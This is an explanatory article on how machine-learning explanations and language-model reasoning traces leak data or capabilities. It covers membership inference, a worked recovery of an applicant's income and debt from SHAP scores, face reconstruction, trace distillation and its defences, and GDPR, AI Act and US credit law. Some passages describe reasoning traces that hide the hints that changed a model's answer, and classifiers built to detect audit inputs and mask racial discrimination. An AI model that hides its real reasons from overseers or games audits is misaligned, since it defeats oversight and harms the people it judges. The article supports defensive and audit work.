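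They measured the attack's success in two ways. The AUC, or area under the ROC curve, is the chance that the attack gives a randomly chosen training record a higher score than a randomly chosen outsider, so guessing gives 0.5. The second measure is the true-positive rate, the share of training records that the attack correctly flags, when it wrongly flags 1% of outsiders (a 1% false-positive rate). Guessing would also give 1%.

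| Dataset | Method for finding counterfactuals | AUC | True positives at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC (home-equity credit) | C-CHVAE | 0.679 | 5.13% |
| HELOC | Random search | 0.503 | 3.72% |
| HELOC | Wachter and colleagues' method | 0.583 | 1.35% |
| Adult (income) | C-CHVAE | 0.507 | 1.34% |
| Adult | Random search | 0.510 | 0.95% |
| Adult | Wachter and colleagues' method | 0.499 | 1.58% |
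| Diabetes (hospital readmission) | Random search | 0.505 | 1.59% |
| Diabetes | Wachter and colleagues' method | 0.505 | 1.13% |

Most of these results are close to guessing, but a leak can be serious even when the AUC is low, as the second row shows. If an attack identified 1% of the training records with certainty and guessed at the rest, its average accuracy would be barely above 50%, even though the people in that 1% would have lost their privacy completely.

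False positives matter because most people are not in any given training set. Suppose a clinic trained a model on 1,000 patients, and an attacker has a list of 100,000 people that includes all of them. At the rates in the first row, the attacker would correctly flag about 51 patients and wrongly flag 990 other people, so 95% of the flags would be wrong. In the experiment, where half the records came from the training data, 84% of the flags would be right at the same rates.

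The best result in the table came from reversing the rule, because with C-CHVAE, training records were closer to their counterfactuals, not farther away. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that the neural network behind C-CHVAE tends to generate records similar to those it trained on. The leak would then come more from the tool that produces the explanations than from the lender's model. C-CHVAE also hindered copying the most in Dissanayake and Dutta's test, so a lender who chose it to protect the model could have increased the risk to its customers.

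The attack worked much better on artificial data with thousands of features than on the real datasets, which had at most 42. On the artificial data, for logistic regression, it could beat attacks that used the model's error on the true answer. Oksuz and colleagues also describe a later experiment on brain-wave recordings, in which adding counterfactuals raised a membership attack's accuracy from 58% to 77%.

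LIME can provide a similar estimate of distance. Shokri and colleagues had found that an attack using the variance of LIME's scores did no better than guessing, and concluded that methods of this kind resist membership inference. *XposedMIA* describes an attack that uses LIME's linear stand-in to estimate how far a record is from the decision boundary. The attacker first calibrates the attack on about 30 to 100 records whose membership is known, which also shows whether training records tend to be nearer the boundary or farther from it. Each further record takes one query. In the best case, the success rate reached 0.95, whether the distance came from LIME or from counterfactuals. LIME's scores apparently did contain information about membership, but the earlier attack used the wrong statistic to extract it.

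### Changing the important pixels

Liu and colleagues used explanations to choose where to tamper with an image. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the attacker ranks the pixels by importance, alters the most or least important regions step by step, and records how the model's confidence changes. A second model, trained with the help of shadow models, uses this record to predict whether the image was in the training data.

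On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the attack reached an AUC of 0.915 to 0.931 across seven explanation methods. It identified 2.2% to 3.7% of training images at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. On the clinic's list, the higher rate would give an attacker 37 correct names and 99 wrong ones, which is far more useful than 51 correct and 990 wrong.

Much of this success came from the tampering itself, and only part of it from the explanations. Liu and colleagues also tested a version that divided the image into segments and altered them without using an explanation, and it also substantially outperformed older attacks.

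Withholding explanations also isn't enough to stop this kind of attack. Oksuz and colleagues describe a related attack in which the attacker sees only the model's labels and works out feature importance without being given explanations, using up to 500 queries. It gets high precision by targeting records that seem especially vulnerable, so the attacker learns little about most people in the training data.

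### Which explanations leak the most?

*DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 explanation methods on three image datasets. Its attacker trains a classifier on the explanations alone, ignoring the model's labels and probabilities.

When they used an ordinary shadow model, the attack barely worked. They then changed the recipe. The new shadow model trained on some of the target's own training images, and its examples of outsiders came from a different distribution. They also ran the attack with 20 random seeds and reported the best. Finally, they tried a shadow model whose training images did not overlap with the target's. These are the true-positive rates on CIFAR-10 at 0.1% false positives:

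| Explanation method | Ordinary shadow model | New recipe, shared training images | Separate training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.07% | 10.38% | 5.72% |
| LIME | 0.37% | 10.26% | 4.60% |
| SHAP | 0.41% | 5.04% | 5.20% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.52% | 4.88% | 5.20% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.11% | 0.95% | 0.93% |

Sharing images with the target explains only part of the jump from the first column, because most of the jump remained without it. The choice of outsiders may explain more. If the outsiders were a visibly different kind of image, the attack could have learned to recognise unfamiliar images instead of training records. An operator should treat the higher figures as a worst case.

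Ben Hmida and colleagues trace the leakage to three properties of an explanation: sparsity (a few features receive nearly all the importance), extreme gradient values, and sensitivity (a slight change to the input changes the explanation a lot). Their evidence comes mainly from adjusting each method's settings. For instance, SHAP leaked less when it scored a few large patches of an image instead of many small ones.

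These properties seem to predict leakage better than the type of method does. On two of the three datasets, the highest leakage came from Anchors, which doesn't use gradients, although the researchers call gradient-based methods the most vulnerable. Anchors returns a small set of features that is enough to determine the decision, so its explanations are very sparse. Leakage also depended on the data. At the same false-positive rate, Integrated Gradients exposed 4.88% of training records on CIFAR-10 and 43.52% on a set of traffic signs.

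### Explanations that contain training records

Some explanations disclose training records directly. A lender who explains a refusal by showing a past customer who was approved gives away that customer's whole record.

Explanations based on influence show the training records that most influenced a decision. Shokri and colleagues found that a training record often appears in the explanation of its own prediction, which reveals to an attacker that the record was in the training data. They also recovered almost all of the training data for some models with many features by choosing queries carefully. Unusual records tend to have more influence, so people from minority groups were at particular risk.

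In *On the antagonism of explainability and privacy*, Müssener, Suntaxi and colleagues (2026) found a less obvious leak in individual conditional expectation plots. These plots show how a prediction would change if one feature varied, with a separate line for each training record. Suppose a hospital publishes such plots of heart-disease risk against age and against blood pressure, and an attacker can tell which two lines belong to the same patient. Each line must pass through the patient's actual predicted risk at the patient's true age or blood pressure. If the only risk that appears on both lines is 30%, and the lines reach it at an age of 54 and a blood pressure of 140, the attacker has learned the patient's age and blood pressure.

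Müssener and colleagues found that all seven explanation methods they studied allowed membership inference, and four let an attacker extract training records. However, they deliberately chose methods whose output includes at least one unprocessed value from the training data, so other methods may well be safer.

### Working out an applicant's details from Shapley values

SHAP scores, also called Shapley values, can reveal the details of the person whose case they explain. In a linear model with independent features, each score is the feature's weight times its distance from the average, so anyone who knows the weight and the average can solve for the feature itself:

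$$x_i = \mathrm{E}[x_i] + \frac{\phi_i}{w_i}$$

An attacker who starts out knowing neither the weights nor the averages can learn both from two applications of their own. Take the first lender, whose model gives income a weight of 2 and debt a weight of −3. The attacker applies with an income of £50,000 and a debt of £10,000, and then with £60,000 and £20,000:

| | Income score | Debt score |
|---|---|---|
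| First application | 20 | −15 |
| Second application | 40 | −45 |
| Stolen explanation | −14 | 9 |

Between the two applications, income rose by 10 (in thousands of pounds) and its score by 20, so its weight is 2. The score is 20 at an income of 50, so the average income is 50 − 20/2 = 40. The same steps give debt a weight of −3 and an average of 5.

The attacker now gets another applicant's explanation, with scores of −14 for income and 9 for debt. The applicant must earn £33,000 (40 − 14/2 = 33) and owe £2,000 (5 + 9/(−3) = 2), although the explanation contains neither figure. With a hundred features, two applications would still be enough, as long as every feature changed between them and had a nonzero weight.

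Oksuz and colleagues report that Toma and Kikuchi proved this kind of recovery is exact for linear regression when the Shapley values are exact. Real services usually return approximations, and these errors matter most for unimportant features. If the lender rounded the stolen scores to whole numbers, the attacker's estimate of income could be wrong by up to £250, and the estimate of a feature with a weight of 0.01 by up to 50 units.

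Luo and colleagues extended the attack to nonlinear models. Their attacker sends in many made-up records, collects the Shapley values, and learns to predict a record from its explanation. The attacker can then predict a victim's record from the victim's explanation. They demonstrated the attack with explanation tools from Google, Microsoft and IBM. Oksuz and colleagues report that neural networks were generally the most vulnerable models. They also report that the attack recovered important features more reliably than less important ones, as the arithmetic of the linear case would suggest.

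The attacker still has to obtain the victim's explanation. But the victim doesn't need to have been in the training data, so training the model with differential privacy wouldn't prevent the attack.

### Rebuilding a face from a saliency map

The scores in an image explanation form a shape that can resemble the original picture. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks*, studied a model that recognises emotions from photographs of faces. The attacker steals the model's six emotion probabilities and the saliency map, but not the photograph. The attacker uses access to the model and a separate collection of faces to train a network that turns probabilities and maps back into faces.

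Six probabilities contain almost no information about a person's identity, and reconstructions made from them alone looked much the same for everyone. To measure identification, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise the 115 people in the dataset and tested it on the reconstructions. The classifier was up to 33 times as accurate when the reconstructions also used an explanation. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, it must have identified at most about 3% of the reconstructions made without an explanation in that comparison.

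When the target model identified celebrities, the gain was only up to 2.4 times. Its probabilities already carried a lot of information about identity, so the map added less.

The most revealing single explanation was the gradient multiplied by the image, which contains the pixel values in a scrambled form. Grad-CAM came next, followed by plain gradients. Releasing a separate map for each possible emotion increased the risk further. The paper describes splitting the dataset by image rather than by person, so the attacker's own collection could have included other photographs of the same faces. This may have made re-identification easier than in real life.

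Zhao and colleagues also attacked models that release no explanations. The attacker trains a similar model, generates saliency maps for it, and trains a network to predict those maps from the target's probabilities. Using the predicted map made identification up to 2.15 times as accurate as using the probabilities alone. The predicted map can't contain any information about the victim that isn't in the probabilities, since the attacker computes it from them. It must help by making the reconstruction network easier to train, which suggests that the attack using only probabilities was weaker than it could have been.

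### Inferring attributes the model never saw

A lender's explanation may let someone infer an applicant's sex or race even if the lender never asks for it. Duddu and Boutet trained classifiers to predict sex and race from feature attributions, on four datasets and with four kinds of model. They tested both models that used the sensitive attribute and models trained and run without it.

Oksuz and colleagues reported that the attack worked in both settings. Other features can indicate the value of the missing one. If men and women in the data tend to have different occupations and working hours, the scores for those features will also differ by sex, and a classifier can learn the pattern from people whose sex is known.

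Explanations alone revealed more than predictions alone, and adding predictions to the explanations didn't consistently reveal more. The explanation is therefore the main source of the leak, at least for an attacker with no other information about the applicant. Someone who already knew the applicant's occupation and working hours might be able to guess the applicant's sex from those, and Oksuz and colleagues recommend comparing attacks that use explanations with this kind of guess.

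## Do the visible reasoning traces of language models carry the same risk?

The attacks discussed so far target models that sort records, label images or play games. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. The trace looks like an explanation because it sets out steps that lead to the answer.

Unlike an explanation from LIME or SHAP, though, the trace comes before the decision. Those methods run after a model has decided, and the decision would be the same without them. A reasoning model writes the trace first, then uses it as part of the input for the answer. If $x$ is the question, $r$ the trace and $a$ the answer, the model produces them with probability

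$$p(r, a \mid x) = p(r \mid x)\; p(a \mid x, r)$$

Changing the trace can therefore change the answer. But the answer also depends directly on the question, so a factor missing from the trace may have determined it.

### Does a trace show what determined the answer?

*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes several tests of a trace's faithfulness. In one, researchers insert a mistake, such as changing "3 × 4 = 12" to "3 × 4 = 13". If the final answer stays the same, the model either corrected the mistake or wasn't relying on that step. In another, they replace the whole trace with meaningless filler. If the reasoning mattered, the answer should change. Researchers have also put hints in the question, such as a suggested wrong answer. The hints changed the models' answers, but the traces didn't mention them.

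Those results came from older models. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a later test in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training, although the test used only one kind of hint and one set of exam questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found that reasoning models are more faithful, but not entirely so. One sign of unfaithfulness is answering "yes" to both "is A larger than B?" and "is B larger than A?", with a different argument each time.

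Faithfulness matters a great deal for overseeing a model but very little for copying it, because an argument the model didn't really rely on can still teach another model how to solve the problem.

### Why traces help someone copy a model

Distillation is training one language model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. An attacker distils someone else's model, usually to gain its abilities, so researchers measure the student's accuracy on test problems instead of its agreement with the teacher.

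Suppose a box holds 3 rows of 4 pencils and there are 6 loose pencils beside it. The teacher answers 18. A student that sees only the question and answer can't tell whether to calculate 3 × 4 + 6 or 3 × 6, since both give 18. The trace "3 × 4 = 12, and 12 + 6 = 18" settles it. Training also rewards the student for predicting every token (a word or part of a word) in the teacher's text:

$$-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

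A short answer contributes one or two terms to this sum, while a trace can contribute thousands.

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) compares the two kinds of training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on MATH, a set of competition problems. These are the students' accuracies:

| Student | GSM8K, traces and answers | GSM8K, answers only | MATH, traces and answers | MATH, answers only |
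|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30.1% | 4.2% | 8.2% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7% | 5.2% | 15.4% | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.9% | 6.1% | 44.2% | 10.4% |

The gap probably overstates how much the student model learned from the traces. Training on answers alone teaches a student to reply without working through the problem, and may destroy an ability it already had. An attacker who had only answers would do better to use reinforcement learning, rewarding each attempt that reaches the right answer.

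Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) tested that alternative in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. They found that reinforcement learning alone beat distillation on traces for almost every model they tried. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat both, so traces still helped the attacker.

The two methods work well together because reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to learn from. If a student solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of including a success. If it succeeds only 0.001% of the time, the chance is 0.1%, so there will almost never be a success to reinforce. Distillation makes the student more likely to succeed occasionally on hard problems, even if the traces aren't very good, and reinforcement learning then makes it succeed reliably.

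### Which companies show their traces?

Javaheri and colleagues report that, as of September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all return a summary of the reasoning along with the full answer when developers use their models through an API. The researchers checked this on GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3.6. Claude's summaries were the shortest and GPT-5 mini's the longest.

Google used to show Gemini's full traces. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests Google stopped because it feared distillation. Open-weight reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, show their traces to users. Their developers couldn't hide the traces from everyone, because anyone who runs the model on their own computers can read all the text it produces.

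OpenAI calls the hidden reasoning text "protected reasoning". Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) argues that extracting this text can reveal information withheld from the answer and help others reproduce the model's capabilities. *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which OpenAI published that November, presents such copying as a safety problem. For instance, a student model can acquire a teacher model's skill at finding security flaws without the safeguards that limit how people use it. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a briefing from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise describes traces as a prime target. The companies also have a commercial reason to keep competitors from copying their products.

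A trace can also expose private information, because it may repeat whatever the user or a connected tool has supplied. *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces* (Schneier, 2026) quotes research that recovered hidden reasoning from 315,320 encrypted blocks in session logs. Developers had posted these logs publicly without knowing what the blocks contained. The recovered reasoning included 367 items of personal information and 182 credentials, or about one item for every 570 blocks. The researchers also found that hidden reasoning can contain hazardous information even when the model refuses the request in its visible answer.

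### Allegations of large-scale copying

The best-known accusation concerns DeepSeek-R1, which appeared in early 2025. OpenAI accused the model's developer, the Chinese company DeepSeek, of taking reasoning traces from OpenAI's models. Javaheri and colleagues note that the allegations were later rebutted and then resurfaced.

In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported distillation attacks. Google described one that involved 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) made the most detailed claims. It accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude:

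| Company accused | Exchanges alleged | Main targets alleged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, and grading answers for reinforcement learning |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | agents, coding and computer vision, later reasoning traces |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and the use of software tools |

Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, matching observations by industry partners. Outsiders cannot verify much of this because the evidence is in private records.

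The largest alleged campaign targeted coding and tool use, which a student model can learn partly from visible outputs. Hiding reasoning traces wouldn't have prevented that. Anthropic also alleges that DeepSeek had Claude write step-by-step reasoning for answers it had already completed. These after-the-fact explanations may differ from the original traces, but they could still be good training material.

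The US government has since made similar accusations. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports on a White House memo from April that blamed actors based mostly in China. In September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies' claim that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy.

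The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese government's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

Experiments have shown that distillation works, but claims about how much it contributed to any company's progress remain allegations. The published exchange counts can't settle them because they don't measure how much of the text was used in training, or how good the resulting models would have been without it.

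### Do summaries protect a model?

A summary leaves out much of the teacher's text, so a student trained directly on it should learn less. Javaheri and colleagues tested whether an attacker could fill the gaps. They had a weak language model expand the summaries and final answers into full-length reasoning, then trained a student on the result. The expanded text has to lead to the answer by steps that a student can learn, but it doesn't have to match the hidden trace.

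They first tried this on an open model with 14 billion parameters, whose real traces they could use for comparison. Immediately after distillation, the student model, Llama-3.2-3B, did worse when trained on expanded summaries than on real traces. After reinforcement learning, the two versions of the student did essentially equally well on the two harder sets of maths problems, and both did better than a version trained by reinforcement learning alone.

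The result was similar for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, for which the researchers had also obtained full traces. They had no full traces from Gemini to compare, but its summaries probably reveal just as much. The students had at most three billion parameters and were tested only on maths, so the result may not hold for the much larger models a rival company would train.

By contrast, Webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own study, student models trained on exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity tests than those trained on summaries. After further reinforcement learning, they kept the advantage when they could use more computing power for each answer.

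Both findings could be right. Cybersecurity tasks may depend on details that summaries leave out and that a weak model can't guess. The amount of later training may also matter, since *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) describes OpenAI's reinforcement learning as lightweight. And if OpenAI trained its student models on the summaries without expanding them, it tested a weaker attack.

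OpenAI's recent work on hiding traces has made them much harder to extract. In the company's automated tests, attempts to extract reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. This secrecy protects less if attackers can do as well with summaries, because they then don't need the exact text.

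Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods cut the amount of data distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. That figure doesn't measure how much the distillers' models learned from the data they did collect.

### Writing traces that teach badly

An operator could instead show full traces but make them harmful to train on. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, introduced a way to do this one token at a time. The operator doesn't know which student the attacker will train, so it uses another small model, the proxy, as a substitute:

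1. The operator measures the proxy's error on a task such as maths and computes the gradient of that error, $g$, with respect to the proxy's parameters $\theta_P$.
2. The operator makes a second version of the proxy by moving its parameters a tiny step $\epsilon$ in that direction, which makes it slightly worse at the task.
3. Before the teacher writes each token, the operator compares how likely the two proxies are to write each candidate:

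$$\hat\Delta = \frac{\log p(\cdot \mid \theta_P + \epsilon g) - \log p(\cdot \mid \theta_P)}{\epsilon}$$

4. The teacher then picks a token with probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\log p_{\text{teacher}} + \lambda \hat\Delta\right)$$

Here $\tau$ controls how random the teacher's choices are, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. Tokens that the worse proxy favours become more likely, so a student that learns to write them should become worse too.

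Suppose the teacher assigns two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, and $\hat\Delta$ is −0.5 for the first and 0.5 for the second. With $\tau$ and $\lambda$ both set to 1, the probabilities become 36% and 64%. The teacher now usually writes the token that was originally less likely, which may still be a reasonable continuation.

Savani and colleagues used a student from a different model family than the proxy. The teacher could still reach 70% accuracy while its traces left the student less accurate than it was before distillation. When they instead made the teacher's choices more random, the teacher's accuracy had to fall to 20% before its traces did the same harm.

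But accuracy doesn't measure whether people can read the trace. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that antidistillation sampling often produces ungrammatical text, nonsensical tokens and repetitive loops. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found traces that switched to another language after a question in English. Such traces would be little help to a user who wanted to check the reasoning, even if the final answer was right.

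The protection also largely disappeared when Javaheri and colleagues added reinforcement learning. They tested three strengths of the defence, which reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original level. After reinforcement learning, students trained on traces from the two milder versions did almost as well as one trained on normal traces. Only the strongest version did lasting harm to a student's performance, and it left the teacher almost useless.

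Rewriting finished traces can look even more effective. In the trace-rewriting experiment, training on rewritten traces cut Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on GSM8K from 57.7% to 8.6%. Discarding the traces usually wouldn't help an attacker, since training on answers alone gave lower accuracy in five of the six comparisons. However, Javaheri and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had tested a defence after reinforcement learning, so student models trained on rewritten traces might also recover.

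*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) proposes rewriting traces so that they disrupt distillation but keep all their information. Javaheri and colleagues doubt that any such defence can last. If a trace contains enough for a person to follow the reasoning, such as the steps of a proof, an attacker can probably rebuild something worth training on.

The US agencies suggest altering outputs only for suspected distillers, without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers with no way of knowing.

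### The case for showing traces

O'Shei argues that users should get the traces because they pay for the tokens and need them to supervise agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little human help. A trace isn't always reliable, but it often gives the first sign that an agent has stopped following its instructions. A user who sees that sign can stop the agent before it deletes a database, for example, but a summary of the trace might leave the sign out.

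Outside researchers also need traces. Interconnects notes that some prominent early research on reasoning built on Gemini's traces, before Google hid them. Tests of faithfulness also depend on access, since researchers can't insert a mistake into a trace they can't see and edit. They can still run these tests on open-weight models, but the results may not apply to models with hidden traces. *Lie to Me* reports that some model families are much easier to monitor through their reasoning than others.

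## What do users, auditors and defenders lose if explanations are withheld?

Marginal leakage is measured by comparing an attack with and without the explanation, and the benefits of explanations should be measured the same way. Developers who have the model can compute explanations themselves, so they lose little if the service stops releasing them. A rejected loan applicant loses more, because they don't have the model and usually have only one application to learn from.

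### Spotting an error and learning what to change

The first lender scores applications as 2 × income − 3 × debt − 60, with income and debt in thousands of pounds, and approves scores of zero or above. Suppose an applicant earns £36,000 and owes £2,000. The score should be 6, which is enough for a loan. But the applicant's credit file wrongly lists a debt of £20,000, so the lender computes −48 and refuses.

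An applicant who hears only the refusal might blame their below-average income. SHAP scores of −8 for income and −45 for debt would show that debt counted more heavily against them. More directly, the lender could give a counterfactual, such as that it would have approved the loan with a debt of £4,000 or less. An applicant who owes £2,000 would then know immediately that the lender's figure is wrong. Saying "your existing debt is too high" would also work, and would reveal almost nothing useful to an attacker.

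The plain sentence is less useful to an applicant who really does owe £20,000, because it leaves out how much to pay off. The counterfactual includes that amount, but it also gives an attacker a point on the decision boundary. People can often catch an error with a vague explanation, but they need numbers to plan a successful second application.

Consumer advocates mostly stress that explanations help people challenge decisions. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from a European federation of consumer groups, argues that people can't challenge an unfair or mistaken decision if they don't know why it was made. The Austrian social affairs ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025) adds that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

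### What the law requires a company to disclose

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. These are decisions that a computer makes without real human involvement and that have legal or similarly serious effects.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) explained what this means in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary, her credit score was good. An Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet broke the law by not explaining the result, and a second court asked the CJEU what the company had to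 tell her.

According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on its judgment, a company that assesses someone's credit automatically must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The court suggested that a company might explain how far different data would have changed the result. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, adds that the company may have to show people data it has created about them, such as a credit profile.

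A company can't refuse to explain a decision just by citing trade secrets. If it believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law can't set a general rule excluding trade secrets from the right of access. Helbing concludes in *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the judgment favours data protection in principle but creates no general duty to publish algorithms. An operator worried about model extraction or membership inference could presumably raise those risks under this procedure, but would have to persuade the authority or court that they were real.

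Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The organisation that uses the system must provide them. The right covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring and hiring, when the decision seriously affects someone. Unlike the GDPR right, it can apply when a person makes the final decision with a system's help. De Cooman argues that the GDPR right concerns the system's underlying logic, whereas Article 86 concerns how an organisation used the system.

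Article 86 has no practical effect yet. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but amendments that the European Union adopted in July 2026 left Article 86 unchanged and delayed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify these systems as high-risk. Until those rules apply, no system counts as high-risk, so nobody has to provide the explanation. The European Commission acknowledged this consequence when it proposed a delay, in a presentation reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025).

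Some people may have to wait longer, because under the amended Act a high-risk system already in use before the new date generally falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. A lender that keeps an old scoring system unchanged could avoid Article 86 after 2027, although the GDPR might still apply. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to send an adverse action notice with its reasons. Bankers Compliance's *CFPB Issues Adverse Action Circular* quotes the regulation as requiring that the reasons be specific and include the principal ones. It isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

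In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that lenders must give specific reasons even when their algorithm is too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. The bureau withdrew this guidance in May 2025, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022). The withdrawal didn't repeal the regulation that the guidance interpreted.

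Later CFPB guidance (2024) quotes a further requirement that the reasons accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored". A lender that took its reasons from an unfaithful LIME explanation could therefore break the rule unintentionally. But the notice doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. Under Regulation B's official commentary, the lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the applicant had lived there too briefly.

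None of these laws mentions gradients or feature rankings, so the answers below are interpretations of the texts:

| Legal duty | Raw gradient | Ranking of features | Plain reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | No, because few people could understand it | Probably not alone, because it doesn't show how the company used the data | Yes, if they explain how the person's own data led to the result |
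| AI Act Article 86 | No | Not alone, because it leaves out the system's role | Yes, if they also describe that role |
| US adverse action notice | No | Yes, if it accurately names the main factors in words | Yes |

The kind of explanation that is least useful to an applicant is therefore the one that most helps an attacker copy a neural network or fool an image classifier. The GDPR creates more tension between explanation and security. The CJEU has suggested telling people how different data would have changed the decision, which amounts to giving them a counterfactual, and a single exact counterfactual can reveal a linear model's whole decision boundary.

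These duties are much narrower than the access that most attacks assume. They cover decisions about real people, so a lender doesn't have to explain 1,000 decisions about applicants an attacker has invented. The CJEU's press release also includes no requirement to give the nearest possible counterfactual. Rounded figures might be enough, as long as they are accurate enough for the person to challenge the decision.

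### Do explanations help auditors find faults?

An auditor might want to know whether a model relies on a feature it shouldn't use, such as an applicant's sex, or on one that only happens to match the right answer in the training data. Ribeiro and colleagues tested the second case in their paper on LIME by deliberately training a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. Every wolf in the 20 training photographs had snow behind it and no husky did, so the classifier learned to detect snow.

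They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, eight of them correct. The two errors were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and what they thought it was using, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations:

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Students who trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
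| Students who mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large improvement, but the task was easy. The fault was visible and affected every image, and the students had taken a machine learning course. Some might have noticed the snow on a second look without an explanation.

Reviewers do much worse when they don't know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to rely on artificial clues and tested three types of explanation, including feature attributions. The explanations were ineffective at revealing clues that the reviewer didn't already suspect, especially ones that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attributions also sometimes suggested that a model was using a clue when it wasn't.

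More information about a model can make people worse at noticing its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its estimates, but they were less able to detect and correct its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

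A dishonest operator can also design a model to pass an audit. LIME and some versions of SHAP rely on artificial inputs that often look unlike real records. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built classifiers that detect those inputs. One discriminated by race on real records but used a harmless feature on the artificial ones, so the explanations could attribute its decisions to the harmless feature.

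Even an honest explanation that gives sex a score of zero doesn't rule out discrimination, because other features can stand in for sex. An auditor would also need to compare outcomes for men and women, which requires data on the decisions and each person's sex but no explanations.

Auditors who can query the system can often make up for a withheld explanation, as attackers do. An auditor can run LIME, or submit pairs of applications that differ only in sex and check whether the decision changes. Withholding explanations mainly hurts auditors who can't send queries, such as a journalist collecting refusal letters from readers. If the letters gave reasons, the journalist might find a pattern that the refusals alone wouldn't show.

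### How explanations help defenders

In reinforcement learning, the most concrete benefit so far comes from *AIRS* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2023), which used explanations to find two bugs in CyberBattleSim, Microsoft's simulator for training agents to attack and defend computer networks. Both bugs were in the reward function, the code that awards points to the agents. Microsoft's 365 Defender team acknowledged the findings.

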